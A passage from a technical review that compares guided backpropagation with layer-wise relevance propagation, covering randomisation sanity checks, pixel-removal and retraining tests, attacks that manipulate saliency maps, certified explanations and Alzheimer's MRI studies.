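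### Good scores on occlusion, bad scores on randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make the most detailed objection to the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them, including Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, also co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. Readers can check the theorems for themselves, but the choice of occlusion as the standard of comparison is open to debate.

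They ran both kinds of test on three classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image one by one with patches from a blurred copy, and measured how far the class probability fell. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the result looks less strange than an image with grey squares.

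Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients by a wide margin. In the randomisation test the order was reversed. (EfficientNet-B0 uses a smooth activation function instead of rectifiers, so the definition of guided backpropagation is ambiguous there, as it is with GELU.)

One LRP variant sets β separately for each unit, so that the ratio of negative to positive relevance matches the ratio of negative to positive contributions. If the positive contributions sum to P and the negative ones to −N, this condition gives β = N/(P − N), and the shares are the same as in LRP-0. (The supplement prints P + N in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the condition.) The rule differs from LRP-0 only in capping β at 3, which limits the scores when contributions nearly cancel. So the comparison wasn't simply between methods that drop negative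 evidence and methods that keep it.

Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. The similarity measures assign better scores to noisier attribution maps, and randomising the upper layers changes the network less than it seems to.

### Why noisy maps score well

Structural similarity compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B, it is

(2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁) · (2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

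Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance and σAB is the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the means are fixed and the expected covariance isn't negative, the absolute value is smallest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most C₂ / (σA² + σB² + C₂), which is close to zero. Pure noise has zero covariance, so a method that returned random scores would do as well as possible.

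Noise can hide a method's insensitivity to the weights. Suppose a map consists of a pattern with variance 1 that doesn't change at all when the weights do. Without noise, the similarity before and after randomisation is 1. Now add independent noise with variance 9 to each map. The covariance is still 1 but each variance is 10, so the similarity falls to about 0.1, even though the method is no more sensitive to the weights than before.

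Changing the measure doesn't help. Theorem 3 proves the same result for rank correlation, and Theorem 4 covers the mean squared difference between maps after each is divided by its root mean square. Zero covariance gives the largest possible difference, which is 2 if the means are near zero. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in the experiments. A map that had truly changed everywhere would score the same, so this measure can't distinguish sensitivity from noise.

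### Why a faithful map should partly survive

The other argument concerns the network itself, f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their weights, and g is the upper layers, which are randomised. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues randomised all layers of VGG-16 above layer 12, using five different seeds. They computed the LRP maps with the γ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the dense ones. Grass, skin and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and parts of a face and hat kept their relevance.

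Residual connections preserve more of a network's original output when weights are randomised. Near a given input, one can approximate a network with these connections as A(x) + B(x), where only A depends on the randomised weights and B is the contribution of the direct path around them. In a ResNet-34, randomising one convolutional layer in the last group left the logits of the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with their old values. The LRP map hardly changed, either as a whole or in the part that came through the direct path. An unchanged map is correct if the output hasn't changed much.

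Their formal version of this argument assumes linearity, which the z+ rule and guided backpropagation lack.

Theorem 2 extends the argument to rectifier networks without residual connections. Suppose a unit receives a set L of large activations and a set S of small ones, and every member of L is at least K times as large as every member of S. The new weights come from a normal distribution around zero. If the total contribution of L is positive, the probability that the total from S exceeds it is at most

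1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(|L| / |S|))

where |L| and |S| are the numbers of activations in each set. With K = 10 and sets of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9%. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore probably keep dominating the output after randomisation. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three classifiers and found that they were mostly low.

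To get from activations to maps, they also need the larger of two positive contributions to a unit to receive at least as high a score as the smaller. They prove this for gradient × input, the Shapley value and the αβ rule, but it doesn't hold for guided backpropagation. If an activation of 5 has a weight of 1 and an activation of 1 has a weight of 2, the contributions are 5 and 2, but the guided scores are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the larger contribution gets the lower score. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why guided maps persist. Zheng and colleagues' account, in which the backward signal aligns with the activations, at least applies to guided maps.

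Large activations determine only how large a contribution is likely to be, and its sign becomes random when the weights are randomised. If only the last layer is randomised, every activation below it stays the same and the explained class gets new, meaningless weights. Features that the lower layers ignore should still score zero, but many of the others should change sign. Binder and colleagues' arguments don't explain why a faithful map would stay identical in this case, as the guided map does.

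They don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change. They also concede that occlusion has its own faults, since it alters the image and its results depend on the kind of alteration.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. (Weber and Lapuschkin also co-wrote the 2022 paper.) The Smooth test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which partly cancels random noise in the map. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, which removes the trained features that otherwise survive in the lower layers.

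In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing made the gradient methods look much less sensitive to the weights, consistent with Binder and colleagues' theorem. The results for guided backpropagation and the z+ rule hardly changed. But the largest gap in structural similarity between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. Averaging 50 copies doesn't remove all noise, but on these figures the noise it does remove accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

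The Efficient test replaces the comparison of maps with a single number:

(complexity after full randomisation − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which rises as the scores spread more evenly over the bins. If the scores fill two bins equally before randomisation and four bins equally afterwards, the entropy doubles and the result is 1. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a positive value, because a random network has no clear evidence for the method to show.

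This avoids the bias of similarity measures, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the map would change completely but the result would still be zero. The test therefore works best alongside others. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial image classifiers, pairs it with a class sensitivity check that compares the maps for two classes.

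*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes the opposite test, which alters the input and the network together so that the network's behaviour stays the same. Any change in the explanation then counts as a fault. For instance, f = 2x at x = 3 and f = 2x − 2 at x = 4 both output 6, but gradient × input gives 6 for the first and 8 for the second.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the original design, randomising the last three dense layers of VGG-16, but treats the result only as a supplementary diagnostic because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. The paper combines the ε rule with a method that splits the network into two streams at a chosen layer, and the maps changed less as the split moved deeper.

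*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises whole networks and, for the same reason, reports rank correlations of absolute scores instead of structural similarity. With the ε rule, the correlation between the trained and random maps was 0.341 in VGG-16, the highest of the methods compared. In ResNet-50, it was 0.250 for the ε rule and 0.254 for the γ rule, close to the figure for integrated gradients. Absolute values and multiplication by the input can produce such correlations on their own, as Sundararajan and Taly found on MNIST, so these figures don't show that LRP ignores the weights. Rank correlation also gives noisy maps better results, as structural similarity does, so replacing one with the other doesn't solve the problem.

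Whether an attribution map passes the randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the top 10% of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The map therefore appears to fail clearly by cosine similarity and pass by patch overlap.

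Two unrelated maps can have a high cosine similarity if neither contains negative scores. Suppose the scores in each map have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The cosine similarity is then about 1/1.04, or 0.96, because the mean is large compared with the spread. Maps from the z+ rule have no negative scores when the output is positive, so a high cosine similarity between two of them needs support from another measure.

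### What a failure and a pass mean

Failing the randomisation test counts against a method only if the network's output changed and a correct map would have changed with it. Reports of a failure should therefore state how far the logits moved and compare the maps using a measure that accounts for sign. Guided backpropagation fails under these conditions when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomised. Its map therefore doesn't show how that layer turned features into a class score, though it does contain some information about the network, because the trained convolutional filters affect it.

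Passing the test rules out only complete independence from the replaced weights, since a program that returned fresh noise every time would get the best possible score. A method can also pass while responding to the weights only in a limited way, as the combined LRP rules did on VGG-16, where randomising the upper layers mostly changed the brightness of whole regions.

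## Tests by removing pixels, by known answers and on medical scans

Randomising the weights shows whether a map depends on the network, but not whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output. To test this, researchers have removed pixels and watched how the output changed, built tasks in which they know where the evidence lies, and compared maps with what doctors know about a disease. Few of these experiments include both guided backpropagation and LRP, and those that do use different LRP rules.

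### Removing regions in order of their scores

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned occlusion into a standard score. They divided each image into squares of 9×9 pixels and ranked the squares by their scores in the map. Then they replaced the squares with random colours one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded the class score f after each step. After L steps, the result is

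AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

where x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and k runs from 0 to L. (AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve.) Finding important squares early raises the result. Suppose three squares are worth 4, 3 and 1 points of the class score, and these losses simply add up. Replacing the squares in that order gives total losses of 0, 4, 7 and 8, which average 4.75. The reverse order gives 0, 1, 4 and 8, which average 3.25.

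The team replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, in 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. They tested LRP with the ε rule and with the αβ rule at α = 2 and β = 1. Both beat DeconvNet and the gradient on all three collections, with the ε rule slightly ahead. DeconvNet came third, and on SUN397 the gradient did worse than replacing squares in a random order.

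People often cite this result in favour of LRP over gradient-based methods in general, but the experiment didn't include guided backpropagation. It did include DeconvNet, which has the same backward mask as guided backpropagation but no forward mask, so we can't infer from its result how guided backpropagation would have done. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did well in the later occlusion test by Binder and colleagues.

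The comparison with the gradient also depends on how the team handled signs. For the gradient and DeconvNet, they combined each pixel's three colour channels into one positive number. For LRP, they added the channels and kept the sign. LRP could therefore rank squares that count against the class last. A map without signs may rank those squares near the top, and replacing them early can raise the class score and lower the method's result. Gradient × input with its signs kept would have been a closer comparison.

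Samek and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because it uses only the order of the squares and not conservation. The test does ignore conservation, but the order depends on the signs of the attributions. They also computed the score at successive stages of training a network on CIFAR-10 and found that it tended to rise with the network's accuracy, so one can use it to compare two methods only on the same network.

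### Strange images and retraining

Removing pixels may lower the network's output because the altered image is unlike the images it was trained on, not because the missing pixels were important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks that they trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

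Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the second figure. It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

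On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the baseline of choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps of noisy copies of an image, did far better than both random choice and the maps they started from. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. When guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. Guided backpropagation also performed close to chance in the RectGrad experiments described earlier. The finding has appeared in several data sets and networks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment.

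Retraining makes the test a less clear measure of faithfulness, because it replaces the network under study. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test measures a series of new models, so it shows how well a method finds the key features of the data set. If an image contains the same information twice, the original network may rely on one copy while a new network learns to use the other. A map that correctly marks the first copy then gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and remove several different fractions of the pixels, hoping to see a sharp drop in accuracy once the last copy is gone.

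They defend retraining with an artificial data set of 16 features. Only four contain the signal that determines the label, but all 16 contain the same, stronger disturbance. They removed the 12 features without the signal first, which they call the worst possible ranking. A linear model lost accuracy quickly without retraining, but with retraining it lost none until the informative features began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

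The conclusion is right about the data, but it may be wrong about the model. Take just two features:

- x₁ = signal + disturbance
- x₂ = disturbance

The second feature contains no information about the label by itself. Yet a good model computes x₁ − x₂, so its output depends on x₂ as much as on x₁, and a faithful map should show this. A linear model can use the 12 features in the same way, to cancel the disturbance, which would explain why it performs worse without them. After retraining, the new model cancels the disturbance with the four informative features alone. Removal without retraining is closer to the definition of faithfulness used here as long as the altered inputs aren't too strange, but a photograph with 90% of it missing plainly is too strange.

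Another weakness of retraining is that the new network can see where pixels are missing, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes as an additional cue. This matters particularly for guided backpropagation because its maps put their highest scores along contours. Painting over a dog's contour leaves a gap in the shape of a dog, and the new network might learn to recognise the gap.

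The other weakness is that a new network can often work out a missing thin line from the pixels beside it, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. It can't do this as easily for a large missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* gives evidence that this affects the ranking. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth and coarse, did slightly better than the paper's own method. The difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps, although smoothing adds no information about the network. A near-random score for guided backpropagation therefore means that new networks could do without the values of those pixels, but it doesn't prove that the original network ignored them.

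### Ten measures on three architectures

In a larger comparison, Guo, Ding and colleagues (*DeepFaith*, 2025) train a network to produce attribution maps and test it against 14 existing methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP. They use image classifiers, with images from ImageNet and from OCT, a collection of retinal scans. They rank the 15 methods on each of ten measures of faithfulness and report the average rank. For LRP they give ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.25, but don't state which layers use which rule.

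| Images and network | Guided backpropagation | LRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCT, ResNet50 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| OCT, EfficientNet-B0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| OCT, DeiT | 12.3 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 11.4 | 10.2 | 5.3 |

A lower rank is better, so LRP is ahead of guided backpropagation in every row. Its lead almost vanishes on DeiT, an image transformer, where both methods rank near the bottom and gradient × input does much better. (Nobody can check the last row from the paper, because the appendix repeats the scores for OCT and EfficientNet-B0 in its place.)

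The software may explain why the results vary between architectures. Guo and colleagues use Captum, whose implementation of guided backpropagation returns the ordinary gradient for a network without rectifiers. EfficientNet-B0 and DeiT normally use smooth activation functions instead of rectifiers, so unless the team modified them, only the two ResNet50 rows contain results for guided backpropagation itself.

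The average rank also hides a consistent split between the measures. These are four of the ten scores for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Procedure | Better if | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the highest-scored pixels first | Low | 0.250 | 0.096 |
| The same, stopping when the prediction changes | Low | 0.340 | 0.186 |
| Add the highest-scored pixels to an uninformative image | High | 0.513 | 0.450 |
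| Remove the lowest-scored pixels first, stopping when the prediction changes | High | 0.407 | 0.374 |

LRP is better at finding pixels whose removal damages the prediction, while guided backpropagation is better at finding pixels that are enough for the prediction or that the network can do without. Results on the retinal scans follow the same pattern for ResNet50, except for a tie in the third procedure. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict in the same way, as in the three-feature example at the start.

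Several of the ten measures overlap. Region perturbation averages the fall in the output as the highest-scored pixels are removed, while the deletion score averages the output that remains, so the two should add up to the original output for any map. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the sums are 0.742 for guided backpropagation and 0.744 for LRP. A third measure averages the remaining output as a fraction of the original. The average rank therefore counts nearly the same experiment three times. LRP does better than guided backpropagation in that experiment on ResNet50, but the size of the gap in average rank depends on this choice of measures.

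*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared guided backpropagation with other methods, but not LRP, on faithfulness, localisation and stability. No method scored best on every measure.

### Small changes that redraw the map

The tests so far take the map of a given image as fixed. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) show that an attacker can change the map almost arbitrarily. In their main example, a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a dog turns its map into that of a cat in another photograph, while the network's output stays nearly the same.

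To find the altered image x′, they minimise

‖h(x′) − t‖² + λ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution method, t is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output and x is the original image. The first term pulls the map toward the target, the second keeps the output in place, and λ sets the balance. Minimising the first term requires knowing how the map changes with the image. For a gradient map, this is the second derivative of the network, which is zero almost everywhere in a rectifier network. During the search, the team therefore replaced each rectifier with softplus, ln(1 + e^(sz))/s, a curve that approaches the rectifier as s grows. They then tested the finished image on the original network.

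The attack on VGG-16 used 100 random images for each of six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP. LRP used the z+ rule, with the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer. The altered maps closely resembled their targets for every method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Results were similar on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

A two-feature network shows how a map can jump while the output stands still:

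f = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f always equals the larger of its two inputs. At x₁ = 1.01 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1.01, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation give scores of 1 and 0. Swapping the two input values leaves the output at 1.01 but changes the scores to 0 and 1. The surface on which the output is constant has a sharp corner between these points, where the gradient changes direction. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, in softplus networks in general, the gradient's direction can change by at most the largest curvature of the constant-output surface times the distance travelled along it. The upper limit on that curvature grows with s.

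The z+ rule's scores don't jump in this example, going from 0.01 and 1 at the first point to 0 and 1.01 at the second. The attack still succeeded against the rule in VGG-16. Smooth changes at each unit thus don't protect against an attacker who can combine small changes in a very large number of units. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns only the gradient.

This doesn't make the gradient maps unfaithful. Both maps in the two-feature example are exact derivatives, and a faithful map should change when the network's local behaviour does. The z+ and guided maps have no such independent meaning, so one can't tell whether a change in them reflects a real change in the computation. With any of these methods, someone who receives an image from an untrusted source can't rely on the map to show what the network used.

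The team proposes computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a low value of s, around 1. This largely restored the original maps for all the methods and needed only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, the map then describes the softened copy, which differs slightly from the network that made the prediction.

### Maps with a guarantee, and grids of photographs

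Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, look for parts of a map that small changes to the image provably can't alter. They label the top K% of pixels in a map as important and the rest as unimportant, and repeat this for 100 copies of the image, each with different random noise. They certify a pixel's label if they can conclude statistically that it stays the same in more than 75% of noisy copies, and otherwise leave the pixel blank.

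The guarantee covers every change to the image up to a length of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls 75% of the time. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, a change of that length alters each value by less than 0.0003. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies. A map computed once, in the usual way, has no such protection.

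The study applies LRP with the ε rule in dense layers, the z+ rule in convolutional layers and the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer. On ResNet-18, LRP kept more certified pixels at the input than any other backward method. Guided backpropagation, the gradient and integrated gradients kept almost none. Only RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and measures the output, did better than LRP. The result is consistent with the limits derived for the z+ rule, whose scores can't grow large and cancel. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same picture would be perfectly stable.

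Anani and colleagues therefore add a test with a known answer, the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021. They join four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, explain one of the classes, and measure what share of the certified important pixels falls in the photograph of that class. Scattering the pixels at random would give 25%. Following Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), they compare all methods at the same layers, so that a coarse map from a high layer isn't compared with a detailed one from the input.

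The known answer is only approximate, because a network may find some evidence for "cow" in the grass of a neighbouring photograph, and a faithful map would then highlight pixels outside the right cell. The network also never saw four photographs at once in training. But a method that highlights every foreground object can't do well on this test, though it can on tests that draw a box around a single object.

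At the input of ResNet-18, the gradient had the best certified localisation of the backward methods and guided backpropagation had the worst. Guided backpropagation's maps mostly marked edges in all four photographs, whichever class the team explained, which fits the method's insensitivity to the class. LRP localised less well than the gradient, but it combined good localisation with many certified pixels.

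The order changed on two larger networks, Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, where guided backpropagation, the gradient and integrated gradients were among the methods with the highest localisation. But these methods had almost no certified pixels on those networks, so their high scores apply only to the few pixels that were certified. LRP again offered the better balance. The team did not run LRP on their fifth network, a transformer.

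Results at the last spatial layer show that a removal test can make a map look faithful even when it contains no information about location. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced nearly constant, grid-like patterns there, with very stable labels but localisation no better than random. In a ResNet, these patterns arise because only an average over all positions and a linear layer remain above, so every position has the same gradient. Guided backpropagation equals the gradient at this layer because no rectifier is left to modify. Anani and colleagues instead attribute the patterns to max-pooling. Removing the pixels these maps marked as important still made the network's confidence fall steeply. The team suggests that the regular pattern of holes disrupted the network.

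LRP and RISE did best in the removal test at the input, with the steepest fall in confidence after the first step. The deletion results in *DeepFaith* agree, though the two studies use different LRP rules.

Maps can also be tested against references derived from known equations. For the Lorenz-63 forecasting network described earlier, Higgs and colleagues use the system's equations to derive one kind of reference map for sensitivity methods and another for attribution methods such as LRP. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance, yet its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical references where it forecast best.

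The mismatch may come from the method or from the network itself, as with a map for "cow" that highlights the grass, and we can't determine which from the equations. The same problem is harder to see in medicine, where maps are compared with anatomy.

### Brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made the most detailed direct comparison of the two methods. They used 969 MRI scans, 475 from 193 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 494 from 151 healthy controls, with up to three time points per person. Their network had four convolutional and two dense layers. They kept each person's scans in the same data split so that the network couldn't do well by recognising people. Its accuracy was 87.96% on 172 test scans from 30 patients and 30 controls.

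They computed a guided map and an LRP map for every test scan, taking absolute values of the guided scores. For LRP they mainly used the z+ rule, and they always explained the output for Alzheimer's disease, even when the scan came from a control. They then summed the scores in each region of a standard brain atlas.

The average LRP map showed much more relevance in patients than in controls. The guided backpropagation maps of the two groups looked similar, and controls had higher totals in some regions, such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum. Böhle and colleagues conclude that LRP shows the evidence for the disease in a particular person, whereas guided backpropagation shows which regions the network is generally sensitive to.

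Much of this contrast arises because LRP divides up the network's score for Alzheimer's disease, and controls usually have low scores. A control with a score of 0.1 has a ninth of the total relevance of a patient with a score of 0.9, however the rule distributes it. Even a rule that spread the score evenly over the whole head would separate the groups.

The guided result may have a similar origin. The network's final step turns two raw scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of disease, its derivative with respect to the difference between the raw scores is p(1 − p). The paper describes the guided map as a gradient of the network's output, which suggests that this factor multiplies the whole map:

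| Probability of disease | Total LRP relevance | Factor in the guided map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Confident "disease" and equally confident "healthy" predictions get the same factor, so we would expect similar guided totals in the two groups. The factor is largest when the predicted probabilities of the two classes are equal. Böhle and colleagues found the strongest guided maps among misclassified people, mostly controls labeled as patients, and suggested that the network's predictions for them were uncertain. In that case, the factor would produce this pattern even if the maps did not differ in what they highlight.

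Patients' LRP maps differed from the controls' maps in how relevance was distributed, as well as in its total. Relevance rose by different factors in different regions, with the largest gains in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, which the disease is known to affect. The distribution also varied between patients: in one, relevance lay largely in the temporal lobe, while in another the frontal areas contributed more.

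The strongest evidence concerns the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Among correctly classified patients, hippocampal volume had a correlation of −0.560 with LRP relevance in the hippocampus, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.096, indistinguishable from zero.

The total score could also explain part of the correlation. Patients with advanced disease are likely to have both a smaller hippocampus and a higher score for the disease, and a higher score raises the relevance of every region. Dividing the relevance of the hippocampus by the patient's total, or comparing it with regions that the disease does not affect, would remove this effect, but the reported correlation uses neither correction. The total may not explain the whole correlation, because all these patients were correctly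 classified in a two-class task, which limits the range of their scores.

If the correlation survived such a check, it would show that LRP maps agree with anatomy, which makes them plausible. The network could still have based its decisions on something else, such as the enlarged fluid spaces of a shrunken brain. A map that highlighted the hippocampus would then look right to a neurologist but not show what the network used. Testing faithfulness would require altering the hippocampus in the scans and measuring the change in the output. For future work, Böhle and colleagues suggest removing important brain areas and retraining the network.

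The maps may also not be specific to the disease. Sixt and colleagues found that z+ maps hardly depended on the upper layers even in a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, the same numbers as in the Alzheimer's network. If the Alzheimer's network behaves the same way, its map for "healthy" would highlight nearly the same places as its map for "Alzheimer's disease", but with a different total relevance. The study produced maps for only one of the two outputs, so it can't rule this out.

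The choice of rule also relies on plausibility. Böhle and colleagues tried the αβ rule with β between 0.25 and 1 as well, but they preferred β = 0, the z+ rule, because negative contributions from healthy tissue can hide small diseased areas beside it, and because they considered the result easier to interpret clinically. The correlation weakened from −0.562 at β = 0.25 to −0.361 at β = 1, which they take as support for low values of β. But a network that weighs healthy tissue against diseased tissue uses negative evidence, so a rule that drops this evidence may match anatomy better while describing the network less well.

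*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviews 75 studies and lists biological validity as one of five properties researchers use to judge explanations.

### Repeating the training

Training a network twice with the same procedure produces different weights but usually similar accuracy. Eitel and Ritter used this to test how repeatable explanations of Alzheimer's classifiers are, according to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020). They compared the average maps from several training runs for gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion.

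The distances between runs were about ten times smaller for the three backward methods than for occlusion, and LRP did best overall. LRP runs also agreed most on which ten brain regions scored highest. The review doesn't specify the LRP rule.

Repeatability is useful to a doctor, who would not want the explanation to depend on which copy of a network the hospital installed. But it is ambiguous evidence of faithfulness. Two networks may reach the same accuracy by relying on different regions, and a faithful method should then give different maps. An edge detector applied to the scan would rank first because it ignores the network and gives identical maps for every run. The distances between maps also depend on the size of the scores, which favors methods with small scores unless the maps are rescaled first. Agreement on the top ten regions does not depend on the size of the scores, so it is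 the more informative of the two results.

In a review, Singh and colleagues describe another medical study, on grading brain tumours. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM both highlighted the tumour and the surrounding ventricles in correctly graded scans. Some guided backpropagation maps also contained spurious patterns, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of unreliable features. Without a test of the network itself, these patterns could equally come from guided backpropagation.

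The table lists the tests in this section with the LRP rule that each one used.

| Test | LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing high-scored squares (Samek and colleagues) | ε rule; αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | Both LRP rules beat DeconvNet and the gradient; no test of guided backpropagation |
| Retraining without high-scored pixels (Hooker and colleagues) | None tested | Guided backpropagation no better than random |
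| Removing high-scored pixels, ResNet50 (Guo and colleagues) | ε = 0.0001, γ = 0.25, layers not stated | LRP |
| Adding high-scored pixels, ResNet50 (Guo and colleagues) | The same | Guided backpropagation on ImageNet, tie on retinal scans |
| Targeted manipulation (Dombrowski and colleagues) | z+ rule, bounded-pixel rule in the first layer | Neither method resists |
| Stability under noise, at the input (Anani and colleagues) | ε rule in dense layers, z+ rule in convolutions, bounded-pixel rule in the first layer | LRP |
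| Certified localisation in a grid, at the input (Anani and colleagues) | The same | LRP on ResNet-18; guided backpropagation on two larger ResNets, with almost no certified pixels |
| Correlation with hippocampal volume (Böhle and colleagues) | z+ rule | LRP, on a measure of plausibility |
| Repeated training (Eitel and Ritter) | Not named in the review | LRP |
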